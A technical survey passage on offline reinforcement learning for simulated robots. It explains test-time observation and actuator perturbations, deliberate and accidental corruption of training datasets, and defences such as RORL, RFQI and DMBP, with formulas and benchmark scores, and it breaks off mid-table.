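# Test-time defences and corrupted training data in offline reinforcement learning

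## Offline reinforcement learning and the two places where data can be disturbed

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a decision-making program, called the agent, learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without trying anything out itself. Researchers use it where live trial and error costs too much or puts people at risk. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where no clinician would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals hold long records of what doctors did and how the patients fared.

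An agent trained by offline reinforcement learning can be disrupted at two stages. Test-time perturbations occur after training and can affect what the agent observes, what its motors do or how its surroundings behave. Data corruption occurs before training and alters the records the agent learns from. It is called poisoning when someone does it on purpose. The literature uses "robustness" for resistance to either, which can cause confusion. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) distinguish testing-time robustness from training-time robustness in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*.

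### Basic concepts

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

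Many of these experiments use Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its state describes its posture and motion, and its action is a set of torques at the joints. Ayabe and colleagues give the reward at each step as forward speed, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques, plus 1. Suppose the robot leans slightly forward (the state), applies torques of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 (the action), moves at speed 2 and arrives in a new posture (the next state). The squared torques add up to 0.35, so the reward is 2 − 0.00035 + 1, or about 3. The state, action, reward and next state, $(s, a, r, s')$, form one transition. The transitions of one episode, which ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, form a trajectory.

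The agent's goal is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The Q function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In practice the agent has only an estimate of it, usually a neural network. The true function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Temporal-difference learning turns that condition into a training rule. For each recorded transition it computes a target,

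$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

and moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards it. If the current network values the hopper's next posture at 250, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 250 = 250.5. An old estimate of 240 would therefore rise.

Changing the stored reward from 3 to −20 lowers the target to 227.5. Replacing the stored next state instead with a posture that the network values at only 100 lowers the target to 102. Because targets contain the network's own estimates, the resulting faulty estimate then enters the targets of other transitions that lead into the same state.

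### Why offline learners stay near their data

The behaviour policy is whatever produced the records, such as a person, an older controller or a partly trained agent. To do better than the behaviour policy, the new agent must at some point act differently, and the records do not show what would have happened then. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering such "what if" questions, and they call the resulting mismatch between training data and deployment distributional shift.

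If the hopper dataset holds only moderate torques, the Q network still assigns a value to an enormous one, and that value may be far too high. An agent that picks the highest-valued action tends to select these overestimated actions. An online agent would try the torque, fall over and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't test it. Designers therefore use several methods to keep an offline agent close to the recorded behaviour.

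Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains the policy to copy the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. It needs no value estimates, but small copying errors can carry the agent into states that the dataset does not contain, where it makes more errors. Levine and colleagues restate a theorem for the case where the dataset labels every state with the best action and the cloned policy errs with probability $p$ on states like those in the data. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2 p$. If the learner can visit new states and ask for the best action there, the bound grows only as $Hp$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the two bounds are 100 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

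Pessimistic methods keep the Q function but lower its estimates where the data give little support. A common method trains an ensemble of Q networks and uses the lowest estimate, since the networks' estimates tend to differ most for actions that are rare in the data.

Advantage-weighted imitation lies between the two. The policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. In implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used example, each recorded action receives the weight $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how far the action's value exceeds the baseline $V(s)$ for that state. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) sets $\beta$ to 3, so an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about twenty times as much as one with an advantage of −0.5.

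Staying close to the data protects the agent from its own wrong guesses only if the data are sound. Yang and colleagues point out that tying a policy to a corrupted dataset can lower the policy's performance or move it away from the original objective.

### Where a disturbance can enter

The path from experience to a working agent runs through collection, storage, training and use.

During collection, a worn or badly calibrated sensor can give false states, and people can make errors entering or labelling data. Yang and colleagues mention that some annotators who rate language models' answers give wrong ratings through carelessness, and others may deliberately reward harmful answers. In storage, logging software can write the wrong values, and an attacker with access to the dataset can edit records or insert new ones. Training usually adds no new disturbance, but it is where bad records lead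 to wrong estimates or poor behaviour. Once the agent is in use, its sensors can be noisy, its actuators can weaken, and the friction or mass of the real machine can differ from what the data reflect.

The same physical fault can cause either problem, depending on when it occurs. If a position sensor is faulty while engineers record the data, the result is data corruption, even if they replace the sensor before deployment. If the sensor first fails a month after deployment, the dataset is clean and the fault is a test-time perturbation.

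### The two problems stated formally

For test-time perturbation of observations, the standard model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The training data are clean. At each step of use, an adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the environment moves on from the true state $s$. The usual permitted set is a ball of radius $\epsilon$,

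$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \lVert \hat s - s \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

so that each coordinate of the observation may shift by at most $\epsilon$. The designer wants a policy whose return stays high under the worst permitted adversary:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu(s) \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)).$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate disturbed observations with a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off and which plans a route into a wall. Their analysis also shows that the problem differs from an ordinary decision problem with added noise. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without an adversary receives no reward when one is present, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. In some cases, no single policy is best from every starting state.

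Other test-time models do not alter the observations. Ayabe and colleagues perturb the hopper's actions, scaling each joint torque up or down by as much as 30 per cent for a whole episode to imitate a failing actuator. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be the worst in a given set. This formulation is suited to modelling changes in mass or friction.

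Data corruption instead happens before training. A clean dataset $D$ contains $N$ transitions, in which every reward and next state came from the real environment. Someone or something alters a fraction $c$ of them, producing $\tilde D$. The learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ receives only $\tilde D$, with no indication of which transitions were altered, and returns a policy $\hat\pi = \mathcal{A}(\tilde D)$. Success is measured by $J(\hat\pi)$ in the original environment, with true observations and working motors, so the corruption can do harm only through the learned policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which studies attacks on trained agents, makes the same distinction and compares perturbing rewards during training to data poisoning.

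Both disturbances can affect the same agent. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) train agents on corrupted data and then also perturb their observations, with radii up to 0.5. They either draw the false observation at random from the ball or sample 50 candidates and keep the one that most changes a reference policy's action.

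### The standard corruption protocol

Most experiments on corrupted data follow a recipe that Yang and colleagues set out in detail. Its two settings are the corruption rate $c$, which is the share of records to alter, and the corruption scale $k$, which is the size of the alteration. The main experiments use $c = 0.3$ and $k = 1$. In the table, "std" is the standard deviation of each coordinate across the dataset, and $Q_p$ and $\pi_p$ are a Q function and a policy that the experimenters trained beforehand on clean data.

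| Altered element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | Adds uniform noise between −$k$ and $k$ std to each coordinate | Picks the state within $k$ std that minimises $Q_p(\hat s, a)$ |
| Action | Adds the same kind of noise to each coordinate | Picks the action within $k$ std that minimises $Q_p(s, \hat a)$ |
| Reward | Replaces the reward with a uniform draw between −30$k$ and 30$k$ | Multiplies the reward by −$k$ |
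| Next state (dynamics corruption) | Adds the same kind of noise to each coordinate | Picks the next state within $k$ std that minimises $Q_p(\hat s', \pi_p(\hat s'))$ |

The adversarial search uses projected gradient descent, taking 100 small steps in the direction that lowers $Q_p$ and clipping the change back into the permitted range after each step. A mixed attack applies all four alterations, each to its own random sample of transitions. If each alteration affects 20 per cent of transitions, about 59 per cent contain at least one false entry.

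At a scale of 1, uniform noise ranges from −1 to 1 standard deviations, so its typical size is about 0.58 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues made the random reward range so wide because they noticed that small random errors in the reward tend to have little effect on offline learners. As a result, the "adversarial" reward attack can be milder than the random one, since it changes a hopper reward of 3 to −3 while the random attack can change it to −30. The gradient attack lowers the value that a reference Q function assigns to each altered record, but it is not a true worst case because it does not search for the set of changes that would most damage the final policy.

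The noise also affects each record independently. A miscalibrated sensor would more likely shift thousands of consecutive readings in the same direction, and averaging over many records does not remove that error. The effect of corruption also depends on how the data is stored. When the dataset holds separate transitions, the protocol can corrupt a posture as one record's next state and leave it intact as the following record's state. Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories, so each posture exists once, and corrupting it affects both roles. Their version therefore has three elements to attack instead of four.

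### Benchmarks and the normalised score

Nearly all of these experiments use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of datasets and simulated tasks for offline learning. It remains in wide use, for example in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026). Fu and colleagues chose simulators because testing a new policy on a real system is hard to standardise. Simulators also suit corruption research because the experimenter knows which records are false and can test the agent in a clean environment.

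Three groups of tasks recur:

- The MuJoCo tasks, named after their physics simulator, ask the hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the running halfcheetah to move forward. Corruption studies often use the "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything an agent experienced while training up to a middling level. These hold between 202,000 and 402,000 transitions.
- Adroit is a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Its data come from human demonstrations, from policies that imitate them, and from expert agents.
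- Kitchen, or FrankaKitchen, has a robot arm that must bring a microwave, kettle, cabinets and other items into a required arrangement. Its data are human demonstrations, some of which never complete the whole task.

Dataset size varies widely. Xu and colleagues count only 3,680 transitions in the smallest Kitchen dataset, so a corruption rate of 0.3 leaves fewer than 2,600 uncorrupted. To study limited data in other tasks, they cut the MuJoCo datasets to 10 per cent of their trajectories and the Adroit datasets to 1 per cent.

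Raw returns differ greatly from task to task, so papers report a normalised score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists a random return of −20.27 and an expert return of 3,234.3 for the hopper, so a policy that earns 1,607 scores 50. On halfcheetah, where the expert earns 12,135, a score of 50 requires about 5,927. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. One offline learner in the tests of Ayabe and colleagues averaged a return of 3,597 on the unperturbed hopper, a score of 111.

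A score of 0 always represents the return from uniformly random actions, but the meaning of 100 differs by group. For MuJoCo, it is the return of an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. For Adroit, it is the return of a policy cloned from human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning. For Kitchen, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A 60 in Kitchen therefore doesn't represent the same level of performance as a 60 in Adroit, and an average across the groups is only a rough summary.

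## How defences against test-time perturbation work

Defences against test-time perturbation act either during training or at run time. Smoothing and distributionally robust learning change the training procedure to make the policy less sensitive to disturbance. Run-time cleaning leaves the policy unchanged and adds a second model that repairs each observation before the policy uses it. All three methods assume that the training data is sound. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) describes work on testing-time robustness as training on unperturbed datasets or environments and then testing under disturbance.

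### Smoothing the policy

If a slightly wrong observation leads to nearly the same action as the true one, a small sensor error does little harm. Zhang and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound within their state-adversarial model. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the value of a policy that receives true observations, and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the worst permitted adversary. Then

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}.$$

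Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but two returns can differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the inequality is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. In practice, the bound is useful for identifying a quantity to reduce during training.

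For a policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Sigma$, Zhang and colleagues replace the total variation distance with a related measure that is easier to compute. The penalty they add to the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

For each state in a batch, an inner search looks for the false observation that moves the mean action furthest. An outer step then adjusts the network so that the action moves less. The gradient is zero at $s$, so plain gradient ascent cannot start there, and one version takes noisy gradient steps instead. Another version uses convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounding functions, to compute a proven upper bound on how far any permitted perturbation can move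 the action. For agents that pick from a short list of actions, as in video games, the penalty instead keeps the top-ranked action the same throughout the ball.

Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to agents trained online with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The attacks could shift each observation coordinate by 0.075 on a normalised scale. An ordinary hopper scored 3,168 without attack and about 730 under the strongest of five attacks, while one trained with the penalty scored 3,523 and 1,403. The gain was much larger on a simulated humanoid with 376 state coordinates, where the return under attack rose from 884 to 6,074. Training on attacked observations worked badly. A hopper attacked in half of its training steps scored only 174 even without attack at test time.

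The strength of the attack also mattered. Against the ordinary hopper, an attack guided by the agent's own value function reduced the return to 1,799, while one guided by a Q function that the experimenters had trained for the attack reduced it to 779. A defence tested only against the weaker attack would look better than it is. The 2020 scores are now dated, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still uses the same formulation, with the same ball of permitted observations and the same goal of a high return under perturbed observations.

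### Smoothing from a fixed dataset

The smoothing penalty can be used offline because it compares the network's outputs at a recorded state and at slightly perturbed versions of that state. It does not require attacking the agent in the environment and recording what follows, which an offline learner cannot do. However, some perturbed states lie outside the data, where the Q function may be far too high, and smoothing can spread these inflated values further.

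Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) combine smoothing with pessimism in *RORL* to deal with this. They first examined conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular pessimistic method, on a walker2d dataset. Tiny changes in the observation caused large swings in CQL's Q values, and the agent's performance dropped accordingly.

RORL, short for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning, trains ten Q networks and one policy. Each recorded transition contributes to the Q networks' training in three ways:

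- For the recorded state and action $(s,a)$, network $i$ learns from a temporal-difference target that uses the lowest of the ten estimates for the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{j} Q_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big].$$

 In this formula $\alpha$ is a small weight that favours some randomness in the policy.

- For a perturbed state with the recorded action $(\hat s, a)$, the loss penalises the difference $\delta = Q_i(\hat s,a) - Q_i(s,a)$:

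$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big[(1-\tau)\,\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau\,\min(\delta,0)^2\big], \qquad \tau \le 0.5.$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, overvaluing the perturbed state by 10 gives a loss of 80, and undervaluing it by 10 gives a loss of 20. Overestimates usually receive the heavier penalty because they are the greater danger in offline learning.

- For a perturbed state with an action $\hat a$ from the current policy, the target is $Q_i(\hat s,\hat a) - u(\hat s,\hat a)$, where $u$ is the standard deviation across the ten networks. If five networks estimate 200 and five estimate 300, $u$ is 50 and every network's target lies 50 below its own estimate. Where the networks agree, the targets barely change.

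The total loss for each Q network is the squared temporal-difference error plus weighted versions of the other two terms. The policy then maximises the lowest Q estimate, with a smoothing penalty like that of Zhang and colleagues:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\min_j Q_j(s,a) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta_P \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big].$$

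$D_J$ is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, where the divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The method produces an ordinary policy that needs no extra computation when deployed. It computes the target $y$ from the recorded reward and next state without checking them, so it assumes that they are correct.

RORL averaged a normalised score of 85.7 over 15 D4RL datasets for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, with clean data and undisturbed observations. CQL averaged 70.2 and behaviour cloning 49.7. The closest competitor, EDAC, which trains its Q networks to differ from one another, averaged 82.9 with 10 to 50 networks and 71.2 with only ten. Smoothing appears to help even without an adversary, perhaps because it improves estimates for states that lie between the recorded ones.

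The agents in that comparison trained with balls of radius 0.001 to 0.01. For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues trained other agents with radii of 0.01 to 0.07 and perturbed those agents' observations by up to 0.3. RORL held up better than EDAC and a plain ten-network method under five types of attack on three medium-quality datasets. Uniform random noise did little damage to any of these ensembles. Gradient-based searches did more damage than picking the worst of 50 random candidates.

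Yang and colleagues removed each component of RORL in turn on walker2d. Dropping the penalty on unseen actions reduced performance most at almost every attack strength. The policy penalty mattered especially for perturbations above 0.2, and smoothing the Q function mattered least. Much of RORL's resistance to false observations therefore comes from pessimism about the states that those observations resemble. RORL takes longer to train, at 29.6 seconds per 1,000 steps compared with 12.7 for the plain ten-network method.

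### Planning for the worst environment in a set

Smoothing does not help much when the environment itself has changed, for example because a joint has stiffened. Distributionally robust learning addresses this case by solving a robust Markov decision process over a set of environments $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \{P_{s,a} : D_{TV}(P_{s,a}, P^o_{s,a}) \le \rho\}.$$

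The set is centred on the nominal model $P^o$, the environment that produced the data, and its radius $\rho$ limits how far the transition probabilities may depart from $P^o$. The adversary may choose a different departure for every state and action. This allows a robust version of the Bellman equation, in which each target uses the worst next-state distribution in the set instead of the recorded one.

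The difficulty for an offline learner is that all its data come from $P^o$ and none from the other environments. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, solve this by rewriting the inner minimum. They assume a fail state with value 0 that the agent can never leave, such as a robot lying on the ground. Rearranged slightly, their formula is

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\eta \ge 0} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P^o}\big[\min(V(s'),\eta)\big] - \rho\,\eta \Big\}, \qquad V(s') = \max_b Q(s',b).$$

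Only $P^o$ appears in the expectation, so recorded next states are enough to estimate it. Suppose the hopper's next posture has a value of 300 or 200 with equal probability, and $\rho = 0.1$. The worst environment moves 0.1 of the total probability from the better posture to a fall, which has a value of 0, so the expected value is 0.4 × 300 + 0.5 × 200 = 220. The formula gives the same value at $\eta = 300$, as 250 − 30. With a reward of 3, the robust target is 220.8 and the ordinary target is 250.5.

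Their algorithm, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), starts from a Q function of zero and repeats two steps. It first fits a function $g(s,a)$ that supplies a good value of $\eta$ for every state and action at once, by minimising over the dataset the average of

$$\max\big(g(s,a) - V(s'),\,0\big) - (1-\rho)\,g(s,a).$$

It then computes the robust target for each transition and fits the next Q function to these targets by least squares. After $K$ rounds it outputs the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state.

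Panaganti and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-case return of this policy falls short of the best possible by at most three terms. The first shrinks as $\gamma^K$ with the number of rounds. The second reflects how well the chosen function classes can represent the robust values and $g$. The third is sampling error, proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\rho\,(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

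where $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ are the function classes for $Q$ and $g$, $\delta$ sets the probability of failure and $C$ measures coverage. This last term grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 0, although the problem then turns into ordinary offline learning, which has no such factor. The growth is therefore probably a product of the proof and not a real cost of asking for less robustness.

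The guarantee requires every recorded next state to be a genuine draw from $P^o$. It also requires the dataset to cover the states and actions that any policy, even a bad one, could reach under $P^o$. An expert dataset would normally fail this second condition.

In experiments with 20 runs per setting, Panaganti and colleagues varied the external force on a cart balancing a pole, added noise to its actions, and changed the stiffness of the hopper's leg joint. On the hopper, RFQI's return stayed nearly level at first and then fell more slowly than that of the non-robust methods. On the cart, RFQI did about as well as a robust method that trains online in several versions of the environment, though RFQI used data from only one version.

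More recent work has extended the theory mostly outside the offline setting. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) covers uncertainty sets defined by two more distance measures, which Panaganti and colleagues left to future work, but its agent learns online. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) reuses one of their group's lemmas for planning. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) is offline and more closely related. Its learner has only expert demonstrations from the nominal environment and must imitate the expert under uncertain transitions.

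### Cleaning observations while the agent runs

Another approach leaves the policy sensitive to perturbations and tries to restore the true state before the policy acts. Yang and Xu do this with the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (DMBP). A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise in small steps, and is best known for generating images.

During training, DMBP takes a stretch of recorded trajectory and adds a known amount of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a state:

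$$\tilde s^{\,i}_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, s_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon.$$

The index $i$ sets the noise level. The network receives the noisy state, the previous action and the preceding states, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. Subtracting this prediction from the noisy state gives an estimate of $s_t$. The previous action and states help by narrowing down what state the robot can be in. For example, a hopper that was upright one step ago cannot now be upside down.

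In use, however, the history consists of earlier estimates, so an error in one can distort the next. Yang and Xu therefore train over $M$ consecutive steps. The first prediction uses the true recorded history, and the later ones use a history that increasingly consists of the network's own reconstructions:

$$L = \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde s^{\,i}_t, a_{t-1}, \text{true history}) - \epsilon_t \big\rVert^2 + \sum_{m=t+1}^{t+M-1} \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde s^{\,i}_m, a_{m-1}, \text{reconstructed history}) - \epsilon_m \big\rVert^2.$$

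On the hopper's expert data, training with $M = 1$ led to severe error accumulation, and values above 6 brought almost no further benefit.

At each test-time step, DMBP takes the noisy observation, the last action and its stored estimates. It runs the denoising process 50 times in parallel, averages the results and passes the average to the policy. The policy needs no retraining, and the same predictor served five offline methods. The table gives normalised scores for two of them under Gaussian noise.

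| Dataset | Noise (std) | CQL, no noise | CQL, noise | CQL, noise, with DMBP | RORL, no noise | RORL, noise | RORL, noise, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.15 | 96.9 | 33.7 | 80.7 | 103.1 | 51.1 | 104.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 79.9 | 48.6 | 73.6 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 0.15 | 47.0 | 28.8 | 44.6 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 58.4 |
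| Halfcheetah, expert | 0.10 | 93.0 | 7.4 | 40.5 | 108.5 | 3.7 | 32.8 |

Cleaning recovered most of the loss on the medium-replay datasets but much less on the halfcheetah expert data. A likely reason is that expert data cover a narrow range of states, so once the robot drifts outside that range, both the policy and the predictor receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. RORL alone was enough on walker2d but nearly useless on the halfcheetah expert data. Yang and Xu did not normalise the observations before adding noise, so these noise levels do not correspond to the radii in RORL's own tests.

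Yang and Xu also tested adversarial perturbations. Their attacker draws 20 random false observations, runs each through DMBP and keeps the one that does the most harm after cleaning. When the attacker tried to change the policy's action as much as possible, on the hopper's medium-replay data with a radius of 0.10, cleaning raised CQL's score from 32.1 to 88.9 and RORL's from 51.6 to 97.5. But under an attack on the Q value with expert data, cleaning lowered RORL's score from 79.8 to 59.4. Twenty random draws is a fairly weak search, and a gradient-based attack through the denoising steps could do more damage.

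DMBP can also fill in missing readings. It generates the missing coordinates while keeping the others at their measured values, and repeats each step several times so that the generated and measured values are consistent with each other. Agents trained on medium-replay data lost little performance with up to five coordinates missing, out of 11 for the hopper and 17 for the other robots.

The predictor learns what a true state looks like from the recorded states, and *ADG* (2025) notes that its design assumes clean training data. Cleaning also takes time at every step. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), which uses diffusion to clean the observations of game-playing agents, found that good robustness needs enough denoising steps, and that further steps slowed the agent down but did not reduce the return.

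A newer method, from *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025), deals with an unknown offset that is fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. For example, a joint sensor might read two degrees too high throughout one episode. A constant offset cancels out when one observation is subtracted from the next, so the method's diffusion model works from these differences and the actions taken. This model, too, trains on data without offsets. If an agent in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall, and the model proposes several such positions. A separate forecasting model predicts the current offset from past ones, and the method combines the two sets of guesses. For the first few steps of an episode, when it has made too few moves to analyse, the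 agent relies on the forecast alone. Ada and colleagues added offsets from real-world time series to standard offline tasks and found consistent gains over competing methods.

### Faulty actuators

Smoothing and cleaning are not designed to handle motor faults. Ayabe and colleagues imitated such faults by scaling the joint torques, and tested how well existing learners cope without any special defence. They trained three offline methods on expert data and compared them with three online methods, on the hopper, the halfcheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. For Ant, they raised the limit on the scaling from 30 to 50 per cent. For the adversarial version, they used differential evolution, a search that produces successive generations of candidate perturbations and keeps those that most reduce the return.

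| Robot | Training | Normal return | Random perturbation | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| Halfcheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Halfcheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

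On halfcheetah, the offline agents kept about 6 per cent of their normal return under the adversarial perturbation, while the online agents kept 58 per cent. The gap was similar on ant, but on hopper both groups kept about 15 per cent.

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the weakness to offline learning itself, but their other results suggest at least as strongly that the dataset is the cause. Offline halfcheetahs trained on medium-quality data kept 59 per cent of their normal score under attack (3,281 against 5,536), a similar share to the online agents. On Ant, offline agents trained on medium-quality data scored higher under attack than the online agents (1,711 against 1,427). The medium datasets cover a wider range of states and actions than the expert ones. They also produce a slower halfcheetah, and a slower gait may simply tolerate faulty motors better.

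Adding perturbed actions to the data did not solve the problem. Random changes to the recorded actions had little consistent effect, and adversarial changes reduced the halfcheetah's return under normal conditions from 10,814 to 857. Ayabe and colleagues changed the actions but left the recorded rewards and next states unchanged, so these no longer matched the actions.

Compensating for the fault can also conflict with the rule of staying near the data. If a motor delivers only 70 per cent of the commanded torque, the policy must command about 1.43 times the usual amount. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, argue that a constrained learner cannot generally be expected to find such commands when they are too far from the recorded behaviour. Such a learner could still learn to compensate if the dataset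 contains the necessary actions and their outcomes.

Their remedy gives up the purely offline setting. They train a policy on clean data, compute a set of perturbations that harm its performance, and then fine-tune it online with one of these perturbations in some episodes. During fine-tuning they drop the penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The resulting agents were more robust than agents trained only offline or only online, and most robust when the perturbations in fine-tuning matched those in the test. Raising the share of perturbed episodes on a fixed schedule reduced performance under normal conditions, but adjusting the share to the agent's recent returns limited that loss.

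## What corrupted data does to the learning process

When a dataset contains false records, the harm depends on which entry is wrong and on how the learner uses it.

### How each kind of error reaches the policy

A false reward shifts the target of its own transition, and later updates carry the error to earlier transitions, multiplying it by $\gamma$ at each step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 20 is still about 18 ten steps earlier, unless correct records from the same region reduce it. If every target contains the same bias $b$, the final error $e$ satisfies $e = b + \gamma e$, so $e = b/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times the bias for this $\gamma$. The ranking of actions stays largely intact if the bias is equal everywhere, but not if it favours some actions over others.

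A false next state makes the learner look up the value of the wrong state. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, point out that corrupted rewards and next states bias both parts of the target, and that this bias can build up over time. They study an online learner that stores its values in a table, but its targets have the same form. Noise in the next state can also produce a posture that no real hopper takes up, so the network has to extrapolate its value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how overestimates outside the data spread backwards into other estimates, even when the data are clean.

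A false action is a wrong label for any policy trained to copy the data. It also introduces error into the Q function, because training attributes the recorded outcome to an action that did not cause it. A policy trained with squared error moves towards the average action recorded in similar states, so random errors in the labels partly cancel, but errors in the same direction shift the average.

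When a recorded state is corrupted, the correct action and outcome are paired with the wrong input. The policy learns how to act in a state that never occurred and loses an example of the one that did. Once deployed, the agent receives true states, so its training inputs no longer match the inputs it encounters. Yang and colleagues say this extra distribution shift is why state corruption remained the hardest kind for their own robust method.

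### How existing learners cope

To compare existing methods, Yang and colleagues applied their standard protocol to the medium-replay datasets of three robots, the halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper. They altered one element at a time, at the usual rate of 30 per cent and scale of 1. Of the two methods not yet discussed, MSG is a pessimistic ensemble method like EDAC, and SQL is a weighted-imitation method like IQL. The table's four single-element columns give normalised scores under random corruption, averaged over the three robots.

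| Method | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Random: average score | Random: average loss | Adversarial: average score | Adversarial: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
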